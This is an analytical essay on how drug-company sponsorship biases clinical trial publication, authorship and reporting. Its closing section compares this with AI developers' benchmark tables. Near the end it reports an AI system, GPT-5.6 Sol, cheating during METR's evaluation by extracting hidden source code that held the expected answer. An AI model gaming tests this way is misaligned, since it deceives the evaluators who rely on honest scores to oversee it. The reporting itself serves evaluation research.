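Turner and colleagues could not tell from the FDA's files whether companies had failed to submit their negative trials or journals had rejected them. Other evidence supports Dickersin and Chalmers' conclusion that studies go unpublished mainly because they are never submitted. McGauran and colleagues cite a follow-up of research approved by American ethics boards, in which journals had rejected only 6 of 124 unpublished studies. In another study, of 745 manuscripts submitted to *JAMA*, positive and negative results had similar chances of acceptance. Journals may still be partly responsible, because researchers who expect a rejection may never write the paper, and those who do submit negative results may have unusually strong studies.

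Academics also leave results unpublished. In surveys that McGauran and colleagues cite, the reasons researchers most often gave for not submitting their results were negative findings or a lack of interest, time or money. On average, only about half of the protocols approved by ethics committees led to a publication. Ross, Tse and colleagues (2012), in *Publication of NIH funded trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 635 trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, a public body. About a third were still unpublished a median of 51 months after completion. The study did not test whether the unpublished trials had worse results than the published ones.

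An unpublished trial can have the same effect on readers whether a company conceals it or a professor never writes it up. But a professor who finds null results dull has no particular reason to favour one manufacturer, whereas a company gains by hiding its own drug's failures and publishing its rival's. In Oostrom's data, better results raised the chance of publication much more clearly for sponsored drugs than for unsponsored ones, which fits this difference in incentives. A company may also hold the results of every trial of a new drug, as Pfizer and its predecessors held nearly all of reboxetine's, so a single decision can keep most of the evidence unpublished.

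## Controlling the data, the writing and the authors

When a company publishes a trial, the academics listed first as authors may have joined after most of the work was finished.

### How a sponsored paper is made

Many companies hire an agency to draw up a publication plan. The plan lists the articles that a set of trials will produce, which journals they will go to and when, and the points they should make about the drug. *Ghost Management* (Sismondo, 2007) describes one agency's sample plan, in which ten imaginary trials yield at least 24 articles. Another agency's director defined the aim of such planning as "gaining product adoption and usage". Such a plan lets the sponsor decide how often doctors read about each trial and what the articles emphasise.

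A statistician, who usually works for the company or for a contract research organisation (a firm paid to do research), then analyses the data. Even when the main analysis follows a fixed plan, someone decides which further analyses to run and which tables to pass on. A hired medical writer can turn those tables into a draft, which sets the order of the findings, the wording of the conclusion and the space given to side effects.

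If academic authors join at this point, they can suggest changes, but they may be unable to rerun the analysis. Company staff then review the manuscript before it goes to a journal. Depending on the contract, they can comment on it, delay it or stop it.

A lawsuit revealed how closely one agency managed this process. David Healy, who later helped reanalyse Study 329, and his colleague Dinah Cattell obtained a document in which the agency tracked 85 manuscripts on Pfizer's antidepressant sertraline (Zoloft). It recorded which drafts were with authors, what changes journals had requested and when articles should appear. For some manuscripts, the authors were still "TBD" (to be determined).

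Sismondo estimates that these manuscripts were 18% to 40% of the articles on sertraline from 1998 to 2000. The lower figure is their share of the 479 articles with the drug as a keyword, and the higher figure is their share of the 211 with its name in the title. Both estimates hold only if all 85 manuscripts were published in those years and the search would have found them.

Healy and Cattell reported that the agency's articles uniformly favoured sertraline and under-reported side effects. Other researchers cited these articles more than twice as often as other articles on the drug (20.2 times on average, against 7.7). The agency's articles appeared in more prominent journals, and the agency may have been handling the most important trials, so good management isn't the only possible reason for the extra citations.

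### Ghosts, guests and acknowledged writers

A ghost author contributes substantially to an article but is not named in it, while a guest author is named but contributed little. A paper has both if a hired writer drafts it anonymously and a professor who did little of the work is named as its author. Acknowledged professional writing is different because the article identifies the writer.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many journals follow, accepts acknowledged writers but not ghost or guest authors. Its rules long required an author to contribute substantially to the design, data or analysis, help draft or revise the article, and approve the final version. A later version also requires authors to accept responsibility for the work. The article should acknowledge contributors who don't meet all the conditions.

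These rules let a company keep a statistician who analysed the whole trial off the author list simply by not asking for comments on the draft. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007), in *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, argue that it is wrong to deny statisticians the chance to comment.

Their study covered 44 company-initiated trials from the Danish files that Chan and colleagues had used to study outcome switching. They looked for people who had written the protocol, analysed the data or written the manuscript but were not mentioned in the article, even in the acknowledgements. They found evidence of such ghost authors in 33 trials (75%, 95% confidence interval 60% to 87%), and in 31 of these the ghost authors were statisticians. Five protocols identified the person who wrote them, a company employee in each case. None of these five people was named in the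 published article, although one protocol had stated that its writer would be listed as an author.

The proportion rises to 91% if people who were thanked in the article but not listed as authors also count as ghosts. The 75% figure is more secure, because an acknowledgement can satisfy the journals' rules. *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians* (Wager, 2007) notes that the definition of a ghost author was only loosely based on those rules. Some omissions may have been innocent. About five years usually passed between a protocol's approval and the article, so staff could have changed jobs, and journals usually ask for written permission from people named in the acknowledgements. Gøtzsche and colleagues did not test whether articles with ghost authors were more favourable to the drug than those without.

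About 250 internal Merck documents on authorship, from the lawsuits over rofecoxib, show how the company recruited guest authors. For trial reports, Merck employees prepared manuscripts, alone or with publishing companies, and then recruited academics, who were often listed as first and second authors. For review articles, which summarise a field for other doctors, marketing staff planned the manuscripts, paid publishing companies to write them, and then recruited academics, commonly as sole authors, and offered them a fee.

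The review articles disclosed Merck's role less often than the trial reports did. Of 24 published trial reports on rofecoxib, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support, but only 36 of 72 review articles disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or whether the author had received money from the company.

These documents cannot show how common such arrangements are across the industry, since they concern one drug and came out only because patients sued. But the practice was not limited to Merck. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* uses some 1,500 documents from another set of lawsuits to describe ghostwritten articles promoting Wyeth's hormone therapy. Its author had been a paid expert witness in those lawsuits.

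### A trial run for marketing

Merck's ADVANTAGE trial compared how well patients' stomachs tolerated rofecoxib and naproxen. The resulting article appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2003. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later told the *New York Times* that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, written the initial paper and then sent it to him for editing. Sismondo notes that the article omitted some participants' deaths.

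Five years later the same journal published a study of Merck's internal documents by Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008). *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* concluded that ADVANTAGE was a seeding trial, meaning a trial that appears designed to answer a scientific question but mainly serves marketing. Such a trial can get doctors used to prescribing a new drug by having them enrol their own patients. The Los Angeles Times (2008) called the study the first detailed description of this kind of marketing.

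According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, Merck's marketing division designed ADVANTAGE and collected, analysed and released the data. Merck hid the division's role from patients, participating doctors and ethics committees. After rofecoxib's approval, Merck tracked how many prescriptions the participating doctors wrote for it and for a competing drug. Hill told ABC7 New York that doctors had also received a kit on how to talk to colleagues about rofecoxib, and that the trial was unnecessary because VIGOR was already examining its effects on the stomach.

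In a statement reported by the trade magazine MM+M, Merck replied that the trial's aims were scientific. The company said Hill and colleagues had relied on a limited selection of documents and failed to distinguish its research staff from its marketing staff. The selection of documents is a fair concern, but it is hard to see what scientific question the prescription counts could have answered.

A seeding trial can still compare two drugs fairly. Its main fault is that patients accept the risks, and an ethics committee approves them, believing that the trial's purpose is scientific. Without internal documents, outsiders have to guess at the motive. *Clinical drug trials in general practice* discusses a suspected case in Norway, where a trial of the expensive stomach drug esomeprazole recruited about 400 family doctors who enrolled only a handful of patients each. A sponsor might want that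 many doctors in order to market the drug to them, to recruit patients quickly, or to see how the drug performs in ordinary practice.

### What the contracts allow

In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) examined the protocols of 647 trials with some industry involvement. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved them between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned an agreement about publication, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to reject a manuscript or at least to review it first. The wording was often too vague to tell which right the company had. Kasenda and colleagues cite an earlier study of 88 Danish protocols, in which sponsors could have blocked publication of half the trials.

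Readers seldom learn about these clauses. Researchers published 240 of the 393 trials, and 177 of the articles did not mention the agreement. Another 18 implied that the company had imposed no constraints.

Kasenda and colleagues could not tell how often companies had used their powers, but in their sample 61% of the trials with a restrictive clause reached a journal, compared with 72% of the trials whose protocols left the academics free to publish. The second group had only 39 trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A clause may also influence an article without anyone invoking it, if academics soften a draft because they expect the company to object.

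In a 2004 survey of 107 American medical schools, about 85% said they would not approve a contract that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. The ICMJE advises authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to analyse and publish it.

The right to publish is of little use to academics who cannot see the data, and articles do not reliably show whether they could. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 69 company-funded trials in the *Lancet*. The articles on 64 of them indicated that at least one academic author had access to the data, but 67 of the 69 protocols did not mention such access. "Access" can also mean different things. One author told Rasmussen and colleagues of having access to all the data but not to the database itself. The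 company used its own system to run every analysis the authors asked for.

### What academic authors say they controlled

Rasmussen and colleagues studied the 200 wholly company-funded trials that Hopewell and colleagues cite, nearly all of them published in three leading medical journals. According to the published articles, academics took part in reporting 99% of the trials but in analysing the data of only 40%. In eight trials (4%), academics did everything without the company or a contract research organisation. Companies usually control the trials they fund, but Rasmussen and Lundh (2018), in *Shining a light on industry collaboration*, point to exceptions in which academics controlled the database, did their own analysis and were free to publish.

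The researchers also surveyed the lead academic author of each trial, and 80 answered. Their answers suggest that academics sometimes overstate their control, or define it generously. Fifty-three said that academics alone had drafted the manuscript, but 27 of their articles acknowledged writing help from a contract research organisation. Fifty-two said that academics alone had the final say on the published version, but 40 of their articles had company employees as co-authors, who would also have had to approve it. Only 29 of the 80 said that academics had the final say on the trial's design.

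In 17 of the 80 trials (21%), the answers revealed ghost authorship. One academic, the last author on the paper, did not know who had written the first draft. The rate was far below the 75% in the Danish trials. Companies seem to have become more open about their employees, who were named as authors on 87% of these articles and 64% of the Danish ones. But the Danish researchers checked protocols, whereas Rasmussen and colleagues relied on lead authors, some of whom had only a small role and might not have known about a ghost author.

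Most of the academics were content with the arrangement. Three reported that the company had delayed publication and nine reported disagreements, which they generally described as minor. Sixty-seven were still working with the company or would do so again. The survey could easily have missed the worst experiences, though, because it covered only trials published in a leading journal, which excluded any that a company had blocked. Most of the lead authors also had other financial ties to the company.

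### Spin

Whoever writes the article can mislead readers through spin, wording that makes a result look better than the data show. In 2010 a team led by Isabelle Boutron carried out the first systematic study of spin, in trials whose main outcome was not significant. More than half of these trials had misleading conclusions, according to *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025).

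*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* lists the forms of spin in Boutron's classification. One is emphasising a significant secondary outcome after the main one has failed, as the original article on Study 329 did. Another is claiming that two treatments are equally effective because the difference between them was not significant.

A third is to report the improvement within the treated group instead of the difference between the groups. Suppose depression scores fall by 10 points on a drug and by 9 on a placebo. An article can truthfully state that patients taking the drug improved significantly, even though patients taking the placebo improved nearly as much.

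The definition doesn't depend on intent, and researchers with no sponsor also have reasons to make a result sound important. But sponsorship seems to make favourable wording more likely. Gøtzsche and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which the odds that a trial's conclusion recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice were 5.3 times as high when for-profit organisations funded the trial. If 20% of other trials recommended the new drug, that ratio would mean 57% of trials with for-profit funding did. The study adjusted for the size of the drug's effect, so better drugs are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

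Experiments suggest that spin changes readers' judgments. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* describes a randomised trial in which Boutron's team gave cancer researchers abstracts with or without spin. Those who read the spun versions rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trials as less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed weaknesses without fully discounting the claims.

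Patients may be easier to sway. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) showed 900 people, most of them patients, a news story about a drug, either with its original spin or rewritten without it. Readers rated how likely the drug was to help patients, from 0 to 10. For stories about late-stage randomised trials, the average rating was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. The difference was 1.8 points for early human trials and 1.7 points for laboratory or animal studies.

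These differences probably overstate the effect of ordinary spin. The researchers chose stories with spin in both the headline and the text, and where a study had several, they took the one with the most spin. They also added cautions to the rewritten versions, such as that fewer than 10% of drugs in preliminary clinical studies are approved for use in patients. The trials therefore measured the combined effect of removing spin and adding cautions. They measured readers' opinions, not whether anyone chose a different treatment.

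### The case for professional writers and company review

A busy doctor may take months to write a trial report that a professional could draft in weeks, and a trained writer should know what journals require. Sismondo quotes the view that professional writers can benefit science "when used in a responsible manner", and notes that some independent research groups also hire them. In interviews for *Barriers to publishing early phase clinical trials*, cancer specialists named a lack of resources as one obstacle to publishing, so help with writing might get more results published.

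There is little evidence, however, that writers make papers faster or more complete. One agency claimed in its advertising to have written and submitted more than 500 manuscripts, with an acceptance rate of 80%. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the articles reported the results in full. Kasenda and colleagues found full articles for 60% of company-sponsored trials and 60% of those led by academics, although companies can more easily afford writers. This comparison is indirect, because the study did not record who had used a writer.

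Company staff know the dataset best and can correct an academic's mistakes, so their review might make an article more accurate. But despite this knowledge, the ADVANTAGE article omitted deaths and the VIGOR article omitted three heart attacks. Those cases came to light through lawsuits, so they do not show how often review fails or how many errors it catches. A writing agency also has a commercial reason to please its client. *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* argues that the arrangement is less concerning when an academic group hires the writer and keeps control of the data and the final analysis, provided the article states what the writer did.

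Confidentiality can justify delaying publication, but it doesn't justify letting a sponsor veto it. Kasenda and colleagues accept that a company may need time to file a patent, and that publishing one hospital's results before those of the whole trial could confuse readers, but they argue that such restrictions should have a time limit. One author in Rasmussen's survey had signed an agreement that let the sponsor request up to 30 days' confidentiality for patent protection. A clause like that can protect an invention without giving the company any say over the article's conclusions.

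## What registration, data access and independent trials have achieved

Lawsuits and regulators' files exposed much of the misreporting about rofecoxib, paroxetine and gabapentin, usually after doctors had prescribed the drugs for years. Since 2005, journals and governments have introduced rules meant to make such misreporting harder. Joel Lexchin, who co-wrote the Cochrane review on sponsorship, told the Canadian journal CMAJ in 2013 that a decade of changes had made no difference to the bias. But the review's first edition covered studies published up to 2010, so most of its trials must have begun before the new rules. Later evidence is more encouraging for some safeguards than for others.

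### Registering trials and reporting results

If a company has to enter a trial and its primary outcome in a public registry beforehand, it can't hide a failed trial completely, and readers can compare the planned outcome with the published one. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. When the leading journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, the number of entries rose from 13,153 in May to 22,714 in October.

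The journals' rule does not require anyone to report results, but the American law of 2007 does for some trials, generally within a year of completion. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, most of the 500,000 or more studies in the registry fall outside the law, including observational studies and phase 1 drug trials. The European Union's trial regulation, which has applied since 2022, requires sponsors to submit a scientific summary and a summary for laypeople, generally within a year, or within six months if the trial included children.

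Many sponsors miss these deadlines. The FDA (2026) estimated in April that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the American law had no results in the registry. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded. The agency can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*, it had fined nobody in the previous five years. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight formal notices and no fines. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent two more notices in October. Even a full year of fines at $10,000 a day would total $3.65 million, about a sixth of the median cost of a company's phase 3 trial.

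The law may help even without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* gives a reporting rate of 46% for the universities' trials and 77% for trials under American mandates, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Sponsors also seem to do better with studies the FDA requires after approving a drug. RAPS's *Study* describes research that found companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and made most of the results public.

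European figures are similar to the American ones or worse. TranspariMED, a campaign for trial transparency, describes a study of the first 234 trials that had to report under the new regulation. Sponsors had reported 116 fully and on time and 20 late, and had not fully reported the other 98. Some had posted nothing, and others had posted a summary without the main results or with the data blacked out, according to Clinical Leader (2026), which notes that the study had not yet been peer reviewed. In a larger count by the website ctis.eu, 1,084 of 1,764 trials (61.5%) had summaries posted on time. According to the site, whose operator is not identified there, a missing summary does not prove a breach.

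National regulators in Europe can punish sponsors that don't post trial results, but so far they have relied mainly on reminders. In 2025 these substantially increased the number of results posted, according to Mondaq's *Clinical Trials Regulation In Ireland And The EU*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has since promised to monitor compliance better and publish regular figures on it.

### Fewer positive heart trials

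Registration should also change what published trials show. The best-known evidence that it does is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

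Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin suspected that some earlier investigators had chosen their primary outcome after seeing the results. They noted that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. The investigators might have presented that benefit as the main result if they had not already named a primary outcome.

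The dates don't fit this explanation well. Kaplan and Irvin list 18 of the 25 later trials as beginning before 2000, so investigators couldn't have entered them in the registry at the start. An entry made shortly before publication doesn't show which outcome the investigators had originally planned.

Much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the NHLBI took a direct part in designing and running more of its trials. At least seven of the later trials tested hormones or vitamins, which had looked promising largely because of observational studies. The earlier trials also relied more on surrogate outcomes, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, but this difference can't be the main reason for the decline. By a rough sorting of the list, 7 of the 14 earlier trials that measured events such as deaths and strokes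 were positive, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

Kaplan and Irvin accept that their study cannot show that registration caused the decline. The study is also weak evidence about sponsors, because a public body funded every trial. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was close to zero among registered trials. This finding is more relevant to company trials, although it is based on few trials.

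### Outcome switching after registration

Registration can prevent outcome switching only if someone compares the registry with the article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They checked every outcome against the trial's original protocol, or against its registry entry if no protocol was available. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change.

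The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The team found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each. The journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs, while the *Lancet* published most of its letters after an average delay of 150 days.

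The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and registry, which had taken Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. Both the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, but their articles included outcomes that had not been planned. *JAMA* also regarded errors in a registry as mainly a matter for the people who run it.

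The editors of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They were right, but articles should still disclose any changes. Their stronger argument was that the discrepancies would not have altered the trials' conclusions. Many of the 58 letters concerned secondary outcomes, whose omission may not matter much to a doctor. Still, 13 of the 67 trials left at least one primary outcome unreported. Goldacre and colleagues did not compare company trials with others, so their results show that journals were failing to enforce the rules, but not whether sponsors switched outcomes more than anyone else.

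### Access to the full reports

A registry summary gives the main results, whereas a clinical study report can run to thousands of pages and include the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed tables of side effects. Researchers used such reports to correct the published record on reboxetine and oseltamivir.

The EMA began releasing clinical study reports on request in 2010, after two Danish researchers complained to the European Ombudsman that it had refused them reports on slimming drugs. In October 2016 it began publishing reports on newly assessed drugs without waiting for a request. It suspended most of this work at the end of 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in stages from September 2023. The FDA does not routinely publish companies' study reports, but since July 2025 it has published more than 200 of its letters rejecting drugs, according to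 BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. An analyst told BioSpace that companies can no longer easily misrepresent the agency's reasons for rejecting a drug.

Researchers can also use these documents to publish trials that a sponsor has abandoned or misreported. In 2013, Peter Doshi, Tom Jefferson and others proposed first asking the sponsor to publish or correct the trial. If it did not, independent researchers would write the article themselves from the original documents. The team that reanalysed Study 329 followed this procedure. GSK let them view patients' records only through a remote computer connection, and they spent about 1,000 hours examining a third of the records.

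Drug companies have objected that wider release could endanger patients' privacy and discourage investment in trials. Campaigners reply that they want full reports made public, not individual patients' records. In 2012 senior European regulators pointed out that outsiders who reanalyse a trial can have interests too, and suggested that they should also register their analysis plans. This seems reasonable, because the experts on both sides of the Study 329 dispute had interests at stake.

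### Telling doctors who paid

Journals also require authors to disclose who funded a trial, so that readers can be more cautious about its results. In an experiment published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether doctors do this. They sent abstracts of invented trials of three invented drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied each trial's quality and its funding statement, which named a drug company or the publicly funded National Institutes of Health (NIH), or was absent.

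The doctors were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in better-quality trials, but they marked down company-funded trials at every level of quality. Their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the NIH had (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71). If half of doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, about a third would after an otherwise identical company-funded trial. The survey asked about imaginary drugs, and doctors may behave differently with real patients.

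Jeffrey Drazen, then the journal's editor, argued in an accompanying editorial that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data instead of its funding. Some extra caution is justified, though, because a company can bias a trial in ways that the usual measures of quality do not detect. But it is hard to know how much to subtract from a reported benefit. Suppose two company trials each report a benefit of 0.40 standard deviations, but the true benefits are 0.40 and 0.20. If readers subtract 0.10 from both, their average will be right, but they will underrate the first drug by 0.10 and overrate the second by the same amount. The company that ran the sound trial gets no credit for it, and so has less reason to run another. CMAJ similarly warned that cautious doctors may dismiss legitimate research that would have improved their practice.

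A discount works even less well when trials are missing. Imagine, as in the earlier example of selective publication, that companies publish only trials that significantly favour their drugs. Subtracting 0.17, Oostrom's average sponsorship effect, gives these results:

| True benefit | Average published benefit | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The discount is about right for the drug that works, but it does not depend on how many trials are missing, so the useless drug still looks almost as good. It also cannot reveal deaths or side effects that an article left out.

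### Whether sponsorship is itself a risk of bias

Systematic reviewers face the same problem more formally, because they have to rate each trial's risk of bias. In 2013 Cochrane published a pair of editorials on whether its standard rating tool should include an item for funding. Lisa Bero argued that it should. Reviewers already rated features such as allocation concealment because research had linked flaws in them to exaggerated results, and research had also linked industry funding to favourable results. The tool's existing items did not account for that link, so she argued that a reviewer who ignored funding would miss a known source of bias.

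Jonathan Sterne replied that funding biases a result only through something the sponsor does, such as leaving out an outcome, and that reviewers should look for those actions directly. Some of what sponsors do also falls outside the tool's purpose, which is to assess whether a trial answered its own question correctly. A weak comparator changes the question, and an unpublished trial is a fault in the body of evidence as a whole.

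Sterne's distinction is useful because it tells reviewers what to look for, and because "industry-funded" covers both trials that academics control and trials that a company runs alone. It works well when reviewers have the protocol and the full report, but they often have only a journal article, in which the sponsor's influence may not be visible. Bero's argument is stronger in those cases. A separate item for industry funding would not solve this problem either. If only companies had tested a drug, every trial would get the same mark, which would not help reviewers decide which trials to trust.

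Cochrane's revised tool, published in 2019, still has no item for funding. Cochrane instead instructs reviewers, in its handbook, to record who paid for each trial and consider how this might have affected it. Andreas Lundh and others have since developed the Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT), which helps reviewers decide whether a conflict is worrying enough to warrant a closer look at a trial's design, analysis and reporting. Reviewers use another tool, ROB-ME, published in 2023, to work out which trials should have contributed a result to a meta-analysis but didn't. They often do this by searching registries, so the tool depends on sponsors having registered their trials.

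### Trials that companies do not control

A public funder can compare the drugs that doctors actually choose between, including old ones that no company has reason to promote. The best-known example is ALLHAT, a high blood pressure trial funded mainly by the NHLBI. In its main comparison, more than 33,000 people took one of three drugs for about five years. Chlorthalidone was a cheap, long-established diuretic, while amlodipine and lisinopril were newer and more expensive.

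The results, published in 2002, showed that patients on all three drugs had almost the same rate of heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease. Heart failure was more common on amlodipine than on the diuretic (10.2% against 7.7% after six years). Investigators had already stopped testing a fourth drug, doxazosin, because the rate of heart failure was about twice as high as on the diuretic. Kaplan and Irvin classify the blood-pressure results as null because no newer drug did better on the primary outcome, but doctors learned that the diuretic, the cheapest of the drugs, was at least as good a first choice as the newer ones.

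Critics of ALLHAT said that the additional drugs its doctors could prescribe combined poorly with lisinopril, so patients in the lisinopril group had higher blood pressure. The dispute over doses in CATIE also showed that public funding does not guarantee a fair design. ALLHAT was not wholly independent, because Pfizer gave it some money and several companies supplied drugs. Prescriptions for diuretics rose only modestly after the trial, perhaps because no company had an interest in advertising the result.

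The trial cost more than $100 million. Comparisons between good drugs are expensive because the differences are usually small, and the number of patients a trial needs depends on the square of the difference:

$$n\propto\frac{1}{\Delta^2}$$

If a drug lowers blood pressure by 9 points more than a placebo but only 3 points more than its best rival, the trial against the rival needs nine times as many patients.

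Several people have proposed pooling companies' money to pay for such trials without leaving the companies in charge. In 2004 Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, suggested an institute within the NIH that would collect a share of drug companies' revenue and commission trials from independent researchers. Italy adopted a smaller version in 2005. It levies 5% of what companies spend on promotion and uses part of the money for independent research. Sismondo told CMAJ that governments should consider requiring independent trials before they approve a drug, and that companies should have to pay for independent statistical analysis.

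Independent trials would be expensive but not impossible to fund. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year. One independent trial of each would cost about $1.1 billion a year at the median cost of a company's phase 3 trial, and more than $5 billion a year if the trials were on the scale of ALLHAT. Companies might pass some of this on through higher prices. But a good trial can also save money. Kaplan and Irvin cite an estimate that the Women's Health Initiative, a publicly funded trial of hormone therapy after the menopause, returned about $140 for every dollar spent. Few trials could match that, because millions of women were taking the treatment. The estimate also depends on a model of what they would have done without the trial.

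### What the rules leave to the sponsor

Registration and data access make it harder to hide trials and switch outcomes, but they don't stop a sponsor from planning an unfair comparison. A company can register a trial that tests its drug against a rival drug at half dose, enrols only healthy patients and stops after six weeks. It can then post every result on time, disclose its funding and comply with all the rules on registration and disclosure. The registry entry may help an expert notice the problem, but it doesn't show how the company's drug would have compared with the full dose.

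The choice of comparator matters more when a drug's approval depends on a single study, because no second trial can make up for a poor choice in the first. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that from 2017 American approvals most often relied on one study, and that companies sponsored a growing share of the studies.

Some countries instead put pressure on companies through drug prices. Since 2011 a German public committee has chosen the treatment it compares each new drug with, and a company generally has to show an added benefit over that treatment to justify a higher price. The company therefore has a reason to ask the committee about its choice before planning a trial. If the company has already tested the drug against a different treatment, the committee can refuse to recognise an added benefit, but doctors still won't know whether the new drug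 or the committee's chosen treatment is better.

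## How the same choices arise when AI developers compare their own systems

When a company releases a new AI system, it usually publishes a table comparing the system's scores with those of rival systems. The company often picks the tests, the rivals and the settings itself, much as a drug company writes the protocol for its own trial.

Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each system attempts the tasks through a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory and limits how many attempts it gets. If *s*ᵢ is the score on task *i*, and *h* stands for a system's harness and settings, the comparison of systems *A* and *B* on *n* tasks is

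$$\hat{D}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s_i(A,h_A)-s_i(B,h_B)\right]$$

Unlike investigators in a drug trial, testers of AI systems can give every task to both systems, so they don't need to randomise. But someone still chooses the rival, the settings for each system, the tasks and the scoring rule. These correspond to the comparator, the doses, the patients and the outcome in a trial.

### Rivals, settings and tasks

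A developer can test a rival's system itself or copy a score that someone else has published. Anthropic's table lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI systems, reports 60%. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and reports the lower figure, but different settings or chance could easily produce a gap of 2.1 points. Readers can compare these scores because both are public, but they would find it harder to notice that a table had left out a strong rival.

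Giving an AI system more computing time, more attempts or better tools often raises its score, just as a larger dose often increases a drug's effect. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of solving each task in a single attempt. If it gets five independent attempts and one success is enough, its chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If a developer gave one system five attempts and an identical rival only one, the results table would show 83% for the first and 30% for the second.

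GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, show how much the harness can affect a score. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one with features OpenAI had designed to manage the system's context, the information it can draw on as it works. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published both scores in September 2026 and treats the lower one as the fair comparison with other systems. The higher score is useful to a customer who will have the same features, but it would be misleading to compare it with a rival's score on the standard harness.

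The same model can score differently depending on which company runs it. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, gave 128 office tasks to two cloud services running identical copies of one trained model. It scored 26.12 through the first service and 62.25 through the second. The first refused requests with more than four images, although the test called for up to thirteen, and the second cut long answers short. A third service passed all the researchers' checks, but they withheld its name because its terms prohibit benchmarking. They knew of no published benchmark in which a service's limits had been mistaken for a model's, but said that leaderboards lack the records needed to check.

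The choice of tasks matters too. The 128 tasks fell into seven groups, and the leading systems scored nearly the same on four of them. Almost all the differences came from database work and from combining data across spreadsheet tabs. A developer that reported only the other groups could truthfully say its system matched the leaders, even if it was much worse at databases. Stenstrom and colleagues also found that leaving failed responses out of the averages changed the order of the systems, much as leaving out patients who drop out can change the result of a trial. They disclosed these choices, but they work for an AI company, Iterate.ai, and keep the tasks secret, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

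### What counts as a success

On long tasks, such as those in OSWorld 2.0, where AI systems operate a desktop computer, testers can give credit only for finished tasks or also give partial credit for completed steps. Suppose system A finishes 50 of 100 tasks and makes no progress on the rest, while system B finishes 40 and gets halfway through the other 60. A wins by 50% to 40% if only finished tasks count, but B wins by 70% to 50% with partial credit. Partial credit is suitable if the user can finish the job by hand, but not if they need the system to do all of it. Readers need to know which rule a table uses and whether it applies to every system.

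Testers also have to decide what to do when a system cheats. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

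| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

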